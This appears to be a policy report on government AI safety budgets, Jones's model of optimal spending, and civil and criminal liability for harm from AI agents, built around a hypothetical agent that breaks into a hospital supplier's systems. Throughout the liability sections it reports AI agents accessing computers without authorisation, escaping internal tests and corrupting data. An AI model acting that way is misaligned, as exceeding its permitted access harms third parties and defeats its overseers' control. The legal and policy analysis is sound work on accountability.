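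The November outages suggested that fixing flaws may be harder than finding them. The new centre could add to the problems of hospitals and councils if it reports thousands of flaws they can't fix. Some of the money would be better spent on engineers who can test and install the fixes.

The AI Biosecurity Lab is supposed to detect outbreaks sooner and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes it as an independent non-profit body that will take both public and philanthropic money. Britain is also putting £1 billion into a government network of national biosecurity centres, which it announced before the lab.

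By a rough calculation, the £165 million for biosecurity would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of an epidemic only slightly. Suppose the money lasts five years, or £33 million a year, and that an epidemic would kill 10,000 people in Britain. If each life is worth £2 million, the deaths alone would cost £20 billion. The spending would then break even if it lowered the yearly chance of such an epidemic by about 0.17 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one roughly every 600 years.

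### How large are these sums?

Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA. At that rate, it spends as much as AISI's yearly funding in less than three days and as much as the whole October package in about 24 days. The table converts each sum whose period is known into a rough yearly amount in pounds.

| Money | Sum | Period | Rough yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|
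| AISI's funding | £66 million | One year | £66 million |
| CAISI's predecessor | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | Up to £7 million |
| CAISI in the House draft | $100 million a year | 2027 to 2029 | £75 million |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Five years | £5 million |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million | Start-up funding | Not comparable |
| UKRI's AI funding, mostly not for safety | £1.6 billion | Four years | £400 million |
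| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research | About $40 million | One round of grants | Not comparable |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | More than $12 billion | One year | £9 billion |
| Private AI investment in the US, from Stanford's AI Index | $109 billion | 2024 | £81 billion |

Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, offered four times as much in that round as Congress set aside for the US testing body in fiscal year 2024. Philanthropists can move quickly and pay for work in any country, but they can't offer access to secret intelligence, and they answer to donors rather than voters.

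To judge whether its AI safety budget is too small, a government has to estimate how much risk more money would remove. The gap between public and private spending doesn't by itself show that governments spend too little, because testing a model costs far less than building one.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) tries to calculate the right amount for the United States. He starts from the $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

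In his model, people spend a share *s* of GDP on reducing the risk in each of *T* years. After that, AI either causes human extinction or the danger passes. The chance of extinction is

remaining risk = *δ* × [1 − *φ* × (1 − (1 − *ξ*)^(*s* × *T*))].

Here *δ* is the risk if nobody spends anything, and *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, *ξ*, is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on the problem for one year.

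Jones's main case sets *δ* at 1 percent, *φ* and *ξ* at one half, and *T* at ten years. It gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 percent |
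| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Spending can remove only 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 percent |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of runs. It was zero in a third of runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or the money did little to reduce it. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, or about 3,100 times CAISI's proposed budget.

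The main result is hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. It reduces each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year. If the cost of all ten years is included and the other inputs stay the same, the best amount to spend at a 1 percent risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the median answer in the largest survey of AI researchers, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP.

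How much the money reduces risk is the least certain input. In the main case, the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 9 million, but it would have to lower it by at least 1 in 3.4 million to be worth its cost to Americans alone. The true effect might easily be that large, because few people work on the problem and the most promising projects may still lack money. The hundredth billion would probably do much less, since there aren't enough trained researchers to spend it well. The case for multiplying today's budgets several times is therefore much stronger than the case for spending hundreds of billions.

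Using a second economic model, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner go further in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if its probability is as low as sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believe. They call current underinvestment "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the money removes the danger completely, which no government spending can do. It therefore shows the most that people should pay for perfect safety.

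### Has the money reduced the risk?

Counting what public bodies produce is much easier than measuring how much safer it makes anyone. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) reports that Britain met all the short-term commitments in its 2023 biological security strategy. Among its achievements, it lists a "Biothreats Radar" that combines reports of threats, and genetic sequencing in hospitals to identify infections quickly. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* adds the opening of a vaccine factory run by Moderna. These are real gains in preparedness, but until there is an outbreak, nobody can say how many deaths they will prevent.

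Testing is somewhat easier to judge. A government could count the flaws its testers found that the developer had missed, and record how long each took to fix. CAISI would do well on both measures for the two flaws it found in OpenAI's agent. A government could also check whether models that passed its tests later caused incidents. Britain's AISI would need developers' incident records to do this, but no British law requires developers to share them.

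Research grants take the longest to show results. A useful sign of success would be developers adopting a method that a grant paid for. Even then, researchers might have found the method without public money, so funders should compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out.

### Dependence on the companies

AISI has no legal powers, and developers deal with it voluntarily, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A company that disliked AISI's findings could give it less time with the next model or stop cooperating. AISI therefore has a reason to be tactful, even if no company threatens it.

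The Biosecurity Lab also depends on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in computing, model credits and other support, compared with £100 million from the government. Credits cost a company less to provide than their face value, and they tie researchers to that company's models.

This matters less for the lab than it would for AISI, because the lab studies diseases and doesn't judge its donors' products. Using the best available models may also produce vaccines sooner. The government could limit the danger by keeping enough money to buy computing elsewhere, and by barring AISI from accepting credits from any company whose models it tests. Voluntary access is harder to fix without a law.

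### Staff who leave for better pay

AI companies can pay staff far more than a government can. Matt Clifford, who advised the prime minister on AI, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and praised the new lab on the company's behalf. Such moves from government to industry can weaken a public body and make people wonder whether officials go easy on companies that might later hire them.

People also move from AI companies to AISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without such people, AISI would know much less about how frontier models work. A waiting period before staff join a company whose models they have tested would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also put off some applicants.

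More money would help AISI hire more staff. If it spent half of its extra £120 million on staff over three years, and each cost £200,000 a year including overheads, it could hire 100 more people, roughly doubling its technical staff.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety research speeds up the technology it is meant to control. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and the same methods made chatbots good enough to sell to millions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that regulators find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. In its model, committing early to a fixed share of computing for safety has little downside, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

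Some safety research could also speed up the development of more powerful models, so governments should choose projects carefully. Work on detecting deception, securing model parameters or repairing hospital software seems unlikely to speed it up much. A method that makes agents more reliable might, because customers also want reliability. Governments could still fund such a method if it reduced the danger more than it sped up development, but they should ask applicants to estimate both effects.

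### Findings that nobody has to act on

If AISI found that a model was dangerous, it could tell the developer and ministers, but no British regulator could stop the release. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and a single regulator with power to enforce them. The data protection regulator, however, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

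In November a House of Commons committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand access to models and pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would supply the technical evidence. Companies might speak more frankly to AISI's researchers under this arrangement, as long as AISI didn't pass everything they said straight to the regulator.

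Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise two difficulties with the human rights committee's plan. A bill would take a long time to write and put into effect, and a single regulator covering all industries might know too little about any of them. Lack of expertise is less of a problem for a law that covers only frontier developers, because AISI already has the relevant knowledge.

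Ministers have not committed to such a law. In October they planned "tweaks to legislation" and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

AISI's findings influence politicians. In late November, AISI told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham then set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. A cyberattack on the Department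 for Work and Pensions, which the government believes involved AI, had also alarmed him. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken both the letter and the attack to get his attention.

For now, Burnham is asking developers to be open and to let AISI evaluate their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If AISI detected half of all dangerous models and developers acted on 60 percent of its warnings, it would prevent 30 percent of dangerous releases. If a law raised that 60 percent to 95 percent, AISI would prevent 47.5 percent of dangerous releases without getting any better at testing. It would have to detect 79 percent of dangerous models to achieve the same result without the law.

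## Can victims make AI developers pay for the harm?

A court can make an AI developer pay for harm its model causes if the victim sues and wins. AISI can warn a developer that its model is dangerous, but it can't make the developer compensate victims. Congress has moved slowly on AI, so lawsuits under existing law are one of the main routes to compensation for now, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

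An AI agent can harm a business that never chose to use it. In May 2026, for example, an attack involving hundreds of software packages led RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, to pause sign-ups. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI has said it is investigating.

### Three ways to sue over one break-in

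Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent from Northfield, the imaginary developer, to compare prices for surgical gloves. To read one price list, the agent breaks into the computers of Calder, a hospital supplier, and corrupts its order records. Calder spends $2 million on repairs and loses $3 million in sales. It has no contract with Northfield, so it can't sue for breach, but Northfield's terms of service don't bind it either.

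Calder's most obvious claim is negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Calder must prove that Northfield owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. US courts often follow a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a filter against break-ins costs $10 million a year, and each break-in like Calder's causes $5 million in losses. If the filter would have prevented five such break-ins a year, Northfield was negligent not to install it. If it would have prevented only one, Northfield acted reasonably and the claim fails.

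Most of the evidence on how many break-ins to expect is in Northfield's own records, which Calder can demand once the lawsuit is under way. Northfield's published safety framework may also help Calder, because a company that broke its own written promise will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

The rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work doesn't currently help Calder. It applies only when the employee has committed a tort, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, and an AI agent currently has no legal duties to breach.

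Under product liability, Calder would have to prove that the agent was a defective product and that the defect caused the damage. It wouldn't always have to prove carelessness, but many US states require anyone challenging a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which can be almost as hard. Whether AI counts as a product is also unsettled. A court let a product liability claim proceed in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. Another difficulty, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, is that an AI system can change after its release, so it has no fixed design to examine.

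Product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, so Calder probably couldn't use it if the agent had escaped from an internal test, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Under strict liability, Calder would have to prove only that the agent caused its loss. Northfield would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, which gives it a reason to ask whether the activity is worth doing at all. Courts reserve this rule for a few activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues they should extend it to frontier AI. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, but a $5 million loss is unlikely to count as catastrophic.

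| Claim | What Calder must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Northfield failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Northfield holds most of the evidence |
| Product liability | The agent was a product with a defect that caused the loss | Courts haven't settled whether AI is a product; internal models probably fall outside the rule |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss | Courts apply it to very few activities |

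The $3 million in lost sales would be hard to recover under all three. US courts usually refuse to compensate people who have no relationship with the defendant for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby but had suffered no injury or property damage. Calder would have to argue that its corrupted records were damaged property, and courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

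### Dividing the blame

Calder could also sue the wholesaler, and a court would then have to decide how much each company should pay. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to do this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). As The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* explains, he traces human choices through five layers:

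1. the objective that the developer gives the system
2. its training
3. its deployment, including its permissions and safeguards
4. the user's instructions
5. monitoring and repair after release.

At each layer, a court would ask whose decision it was, whether that decision caused foreseeable harm and how to divide responsibility. Northfield might be at fault in the first two layers if it rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and never penalised break-ins. The wholesaler might be at fault in the third if it gave the agent more access than the task needed, even though its instruction to compare prices was innocent. If Northfield had already heard of similar break-ins and done nothing, that inaction would also count against it in the fifth layer.

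Hilbert's framework organises the evidence but doesn't calculate anyone's percentage of the blame. He accepts that it would be hard to enforce, because several companies may have contributed to one system, the evidence is hard to get, later changes can remove safeguards, and lawsuits take years. To deal with the evidence problem, he suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, the company should have to show that it took adequate care, so Northfield would lose if it had kept no useful test records.

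Suppose the court assigns 60 percent of the blame to Northfield and 40 percent to the wholesaler, which has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, Calder recovers $3 million of its $5 million. Under joint and several liability, it can collect all $5 million from Northfield. This rule protects victims, but it can make the richest company pay for others' mistakes. Hilbert cites the US hazardous waste law, under which one polluter may have to pay for a whole cleanup. The Institute for Law & AI has recommended joint and several liability for AI harm to Congress.

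Contracts can shift the cost from developers to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A clause like that wouldn't stop Calder from suing Northfield, but Northfield might use it to recover the money from a solvent customer. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto other businesses.

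### What new laws would change

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover damage to property used solely for business. It would therefore help a patient injured by a faulty AI system, but not Calder.

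A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped Calder. It would have let courts presume in some negligence cases that a developer's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour, and companies could have used it as well as individuals. The European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so Calder would have to rely on the negligence law of whichever country it sued in.

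In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is aimed at cases like Calder's. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause.

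Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Calder would still have to prove that Northfield's safeguards were unreasonable, much as in an ordinary negligence case. The bill would also create criminal liability.

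The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. A court could infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the harm was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. The act would also apply to harm that occurred before it passed, which raises concerns about fairness. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill goes further for victims by not requiring them to show that an alternative design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

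The SAFE AI Act draft would do less for victims. In the November announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, its sponsors promised civil penalties, which go to the government, but mentioned no right for victims to sue.

California made a smaller change with AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. According to the website Humanoid Liability, they can still argue that they took ordinary care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

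Other proposals would protect developers. PYMNTS reports that a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would shield developers who publish a model card and key design specifications from some lawsuits over licensed professionals' use of their products. The Fulcrum describes a proposed federal policy under which developers wouldn't be liable for misuse by third parties, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that might lead to excessive lawsuits. That policy would matter most if a criminal had used Northfield's agent to attack Calder.

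### Liability or regulation? Shavell's four factors

In Steven Shavell's comparison, liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risk than the state does, and when lawsuits cost less than running a regulator. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or might never face a lawsuit.

Developers generally know more than officials about their own models, so they can better choose between stronger filters, closer monitoring and a later release. This favours liability, but their advantage is smaller for the most serious risks, which developers don't understand well either. A government may know more than developers about biological weapons or foreign hackers.

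A company's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. If a developer worth $100 billion caused a $1 trillion loss, the victims could collect at most a tenth of what they lost. A precaution that cut the chance of this disaster by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company, so the company would not pay $2 billion for it. The victims would likely collect less than a tenth, because the company's value would probably collapse after the disaster and its shareholders can lose only what they invested.

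Lawsuits may be unlikely even when the harm is small. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that victims may struggle to prove, or even to recognise, that an AI system harmed them. Anthropic reached two organisations about its models' break-ins, and neither had noticed anything. If only one victim in five sues and wins, a developer can expect to pay for a fifth of the harm it causes.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator must supervise everyone all the time. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers to supervise, and a single lawsuit might require experts to reconstruct thousands of an AI agent's actions.

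Shavell concluded that society should use liability and regulation together. For frontier AI, his factors support liability for harm on the scale of Calder's and regulation for harm that would bankrupt the developer.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. Victims would then have more money to claim, and careless developers would pay higher premiums. For example, if a company worth $100 billion caused a $1 trillion loss, its victims could collect a tenth of the loss without insurance, or a fifth if the company had $100 billion of cover.

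Premiums are hard to set because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. If they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will charge both the same. A developer whose insurer pays for its mistakes may take less care. A $1 trillion loss would also exceed the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that the frontier developers would own together. It would enforce safety standards and have its members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. Each developer would lose money when another failed, so they would have a reason to watch one another, and they understand the technology better than an outside insurer does. But rivals who set their own standards might agree to keep them low. Hawley has rejected proposals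 to let AI companies collaborate and help write the rules, and he would probably object to this one too.

US nuclear plant operators share risk in a similar way. Each buys private insurance, and all must contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its policy covers. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, but federal law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount.

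### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been disastrous, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

The $100 billion company in the example would be unable to pay $900 billion of the possible loss. Suppose one such disaster happens for every 500 near misses. Each near miss then represents $1.8 billion of unpaid expected harm ($900 billion divided by 500). If courts added that amount to the damages for each near miss, the company would bear the full expected cost of the disaster while it still had the money to pay.

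US courts would have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally require malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would require neither. The Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages are constitutional. If the near miss cost its victim $5 million, an award of $1.8 billion would be 360 times the ordinary damages. The Court has also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, who would include every victim of a hypothetical catastrophe.

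A more basic objection is that nobody knows the ratio of disasters to near misses. If there were one disaster for every 50,000 near misses, the right award would be $18 million. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to make AI liability consistent, enforceable or fair. Estimating this ratio would be among the hardest tasks a judge could face. The scheme also gives developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would work only alongside mandatory incident reports, and it does nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

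### Is liability a proportionate response?

Liability is unusual because the burden on developers depends on how much harm their models cause. Developers will pay little in damages if sceptics are right that frontier AI is a normal technology, and they will pay more if the models cause more harm, without any need for a new law. Legislators can therefore clarify who pays for break-ins like the one at Calder without first settling the dispute over how likely serious harm is. Where a developer can afford to pay for the harm, liability is one of the least intrusive ways to make it more careful.

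Liability burdens developers even when nothing goes wrong. They pay lawyers and insurers, and some may hold back useful products. Under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, a developer that releases a model's parameters would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from other people's versions. That might discourage dangerous releases, but it could also deter a small company from publishing a useful model. Legislators could repeal such a rule fairly easily, but products that companies had abandoned might not come back.

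Lawsuits can also produce evidence, because courts can force a company to hand over internal documents. But many companies settle on confidential terms, and fear of a lawsuit can discourage them from putting dangers in writing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes encouraging openness by giving companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures. Regulators would learn more, but victims like Calder would bear their own losses. A government could reduce that unfairness by limiting the immunity or by making the developers who benefit from it pay into a compensation fund.

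## When is harm done by an AI system already a crime?

A prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty state of mind (mens rea) to win a conviction over harm involving AI. That is fairly easy if a person uses AI to commit a crime, but very hard if an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter.

### People who use AI to commit crimes

Existing law covers people who use AI to steal, defraud or hack. A criminal who uses the hacking tool ARTEX against a bank intends to break in, even though software chooses the individual steps. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise such cases, including those where people use AI agents to get data for a criminal purpose, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026).

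Some legislators want new offences anyway. *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2026) describes a bill that would make it a crime to impersonate someone with a highly realistic digital imitation in order to defraud. Federal wire fraud law already covers most such scams and carries up to 20 years in prison, so the bill might not change many verdicts.

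An AI developer is rarely guilty of a customer's crime. An accomplice generally has to intend to help the crime succeed, so it isn't enough to sell a general-purpose model knowing that some buyers will misuse it.

### Prohibited images and tools

AI has made some harmful material so easy to produce that legislatures have written new offences for it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Italy's 2025 AI law sets a prison sentence of one to five years for harming someone by sharing deceptive AI-made images, video or audio of them without their consent.

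Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, criminalises making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, even if the person has not yet produced any. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The GUARD Act, a proposed US law, would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026).

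The American, Italian and British offences all concern something a person chose to share, make or keep, so they don't cover a harmful act that an AI agent commits on its own.

### Break-ins that nobody intended

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's summer incidents would make them read like an indictment that included a confession (CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026)). But an employee can have criminal intent, and no US court treats an AI agent as a person who can be guilty of anything, so prosecutors have to find the guilty state of mind in a human being.

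In the imaginary example used earlier, a wholesaler asked Northfield's agent to compare prices for surgical gloves. The agent broke into the computers of Calder, a hospital supplier, and corrupted its records, which cost $2 million to repair. Many American lawyers would sort the possible states of mind at Northfield into the four levels in the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws published in 1962.

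| Level | Meaning | Example at Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the result | An engineer tells the agent to break into Calder's computers |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | An engineer sees the agent breaking in and lets it continue |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and ignores it | A manager reads about similar break-ins and removes a filter to save money |
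| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk, but any careful person would have noticed it | Nobody at the company considers the possibility of a break-in |

The Code defines negligence as a gross departure from reasonable care, which is harder to prove than the ordinary carelessness that is enough for a lawsuit.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that AI companies can no longer claim ignorance. He argued that after several break-ins, another one would be at least "knowing", because the companies know what their agents can do. However, the Code defines knowing that something might happen as only recklessness.

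Large-scale testing blurs that distinction. Anthropic found that a model had entered real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. If Northfield ran as many tests with the same independent risk in each, the chance of a break-in would be 1 in 23,501 for any single test, but the chance of at least one across all the tests would be about 99.8 percent. Northfield would be practically certain that its agents would break in, without knowing where or when. Courts seldom treat such statistical certainty as knowledge of a particular crime. Similarly, a company that builds hundreds of bridges isn't guilty of murder just because it can predict that some workers will die.

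### Would the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act apply?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US hacking law. Four of its offences could be relevant to Calder.

| Offence | State of mind about the break-in | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional | No damage needed | One year, or five in serious cases, such as hacking for profit |
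| Sending harmful code | Knowingly sends the code | Intentional | Ten years if losses reach $5,000 |
| Reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless | Five years if losses reach $5,000 |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentional | None required | One year |

Calder's computers are almost certainly "protected computers", since the term covers nearly any device connected to the internet, according to Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI*. The corrupted records count as damage, and the repair bill is far above $5,000. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly copied data, which might not count as damage, but the offence of obtaining information doesn't require damage.

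The break-in was also "without authorization" if the agent got past a password or a similar barrier. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against a company that got around Facebook's blocks on the company's internet addresses. Under the same court's 2022 ruling in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, reading Calder's price list would not have been a crime if Calder had put it on an open web page. Some of OpenAI's agents used passwords or keys that other people had left exposed, according to Dickinson Wright. Using them is probably unauthorised too, because finding a key doesn't give anyone permission to use it.

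It is less clear who accessed Calder's computers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on customers' behalf. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court ruled that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". Perplexity's customers had told the agent to visit Amazon, but the wholesaler never told Northfield's agent to enter Calder's private files, and Northfield may never have heard of Calder. In an internal test there is no customer, so the developer is the only one who could count as accessing the computers.

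Intent is the hardest element to prove. The Justice Department's manual requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at Northfield or the wholesaler knew the agent was in Calder's computers. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that under current law he would not consider a CFAA charge for such hacks.

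Mondaq suggests that the offence of reckless damage might apply to a company that tests a highly capable hacking model with safeguards off and some internet access. The company may well have been reckless, but recklessness is enough only for the damage element of the offence. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the break-in was intentional.

The closest precedent is the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, whose 1988 program spread out of control across the early internet. The appeals court held that he could be convicted even if he hadn't intended the damage. But he had deliberately released a program that would enter other people's computers, whereas the wholesaler only wanted an agent to compare prices. In a 2021 civil case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system, but Porsche had also meant to reach the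 computer it damaged.

OpenAI's case is somewhat different because it told its agents to hack a test target. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another. For example, someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. But OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test system, so it had no criminal intent to transfer.

British law has the same gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised.

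### Can a company be guilty if no employee is?

US federal law holds a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit as part of their work, if they act at least partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, in a case about a railway whose staff had paid illegal rebates. If a salesman hacked another company to learn its prices for his employer, the employer could be guilty even if it had forbidden him to do so.

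An AI agent is not an employee in this sense. Dickinson Wright points out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Northfield therefore can't blame its software as it might a disobedient employee. But the agent's break-in doesn't establish the criminal intent prosecutors need to prove, any more than a machine's malfunction would.

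A prosecutor might try to combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the court allowed the jury to add together its employees' knowledge. Suppose one Northfield engineer knew that a filter was off, another knew that the test network had a route to the internet, and a third saw strange traffic. Together, these facts should have alarmed the company and might help to prove that it knew of the danger, but courts have been reluctant to infer an intent to commit a crime by combining what innocent people knew.

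### Executives who could have prevented the crime

In a few areas of US law, the responsible corporate officer doctrine allows an executive to be found guilty of an offence without intending it or even knowing about it. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's manager for shipping mislabelled and substandard drugs. The jury had acquitted the company itself.

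The Court explained the doctrine more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). Park was president of a national supermarket chain, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated sanitation to others, but he had the authority to correct the problem and had failed to do so. The Court said that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that either executive knew the eggs were contaminated.

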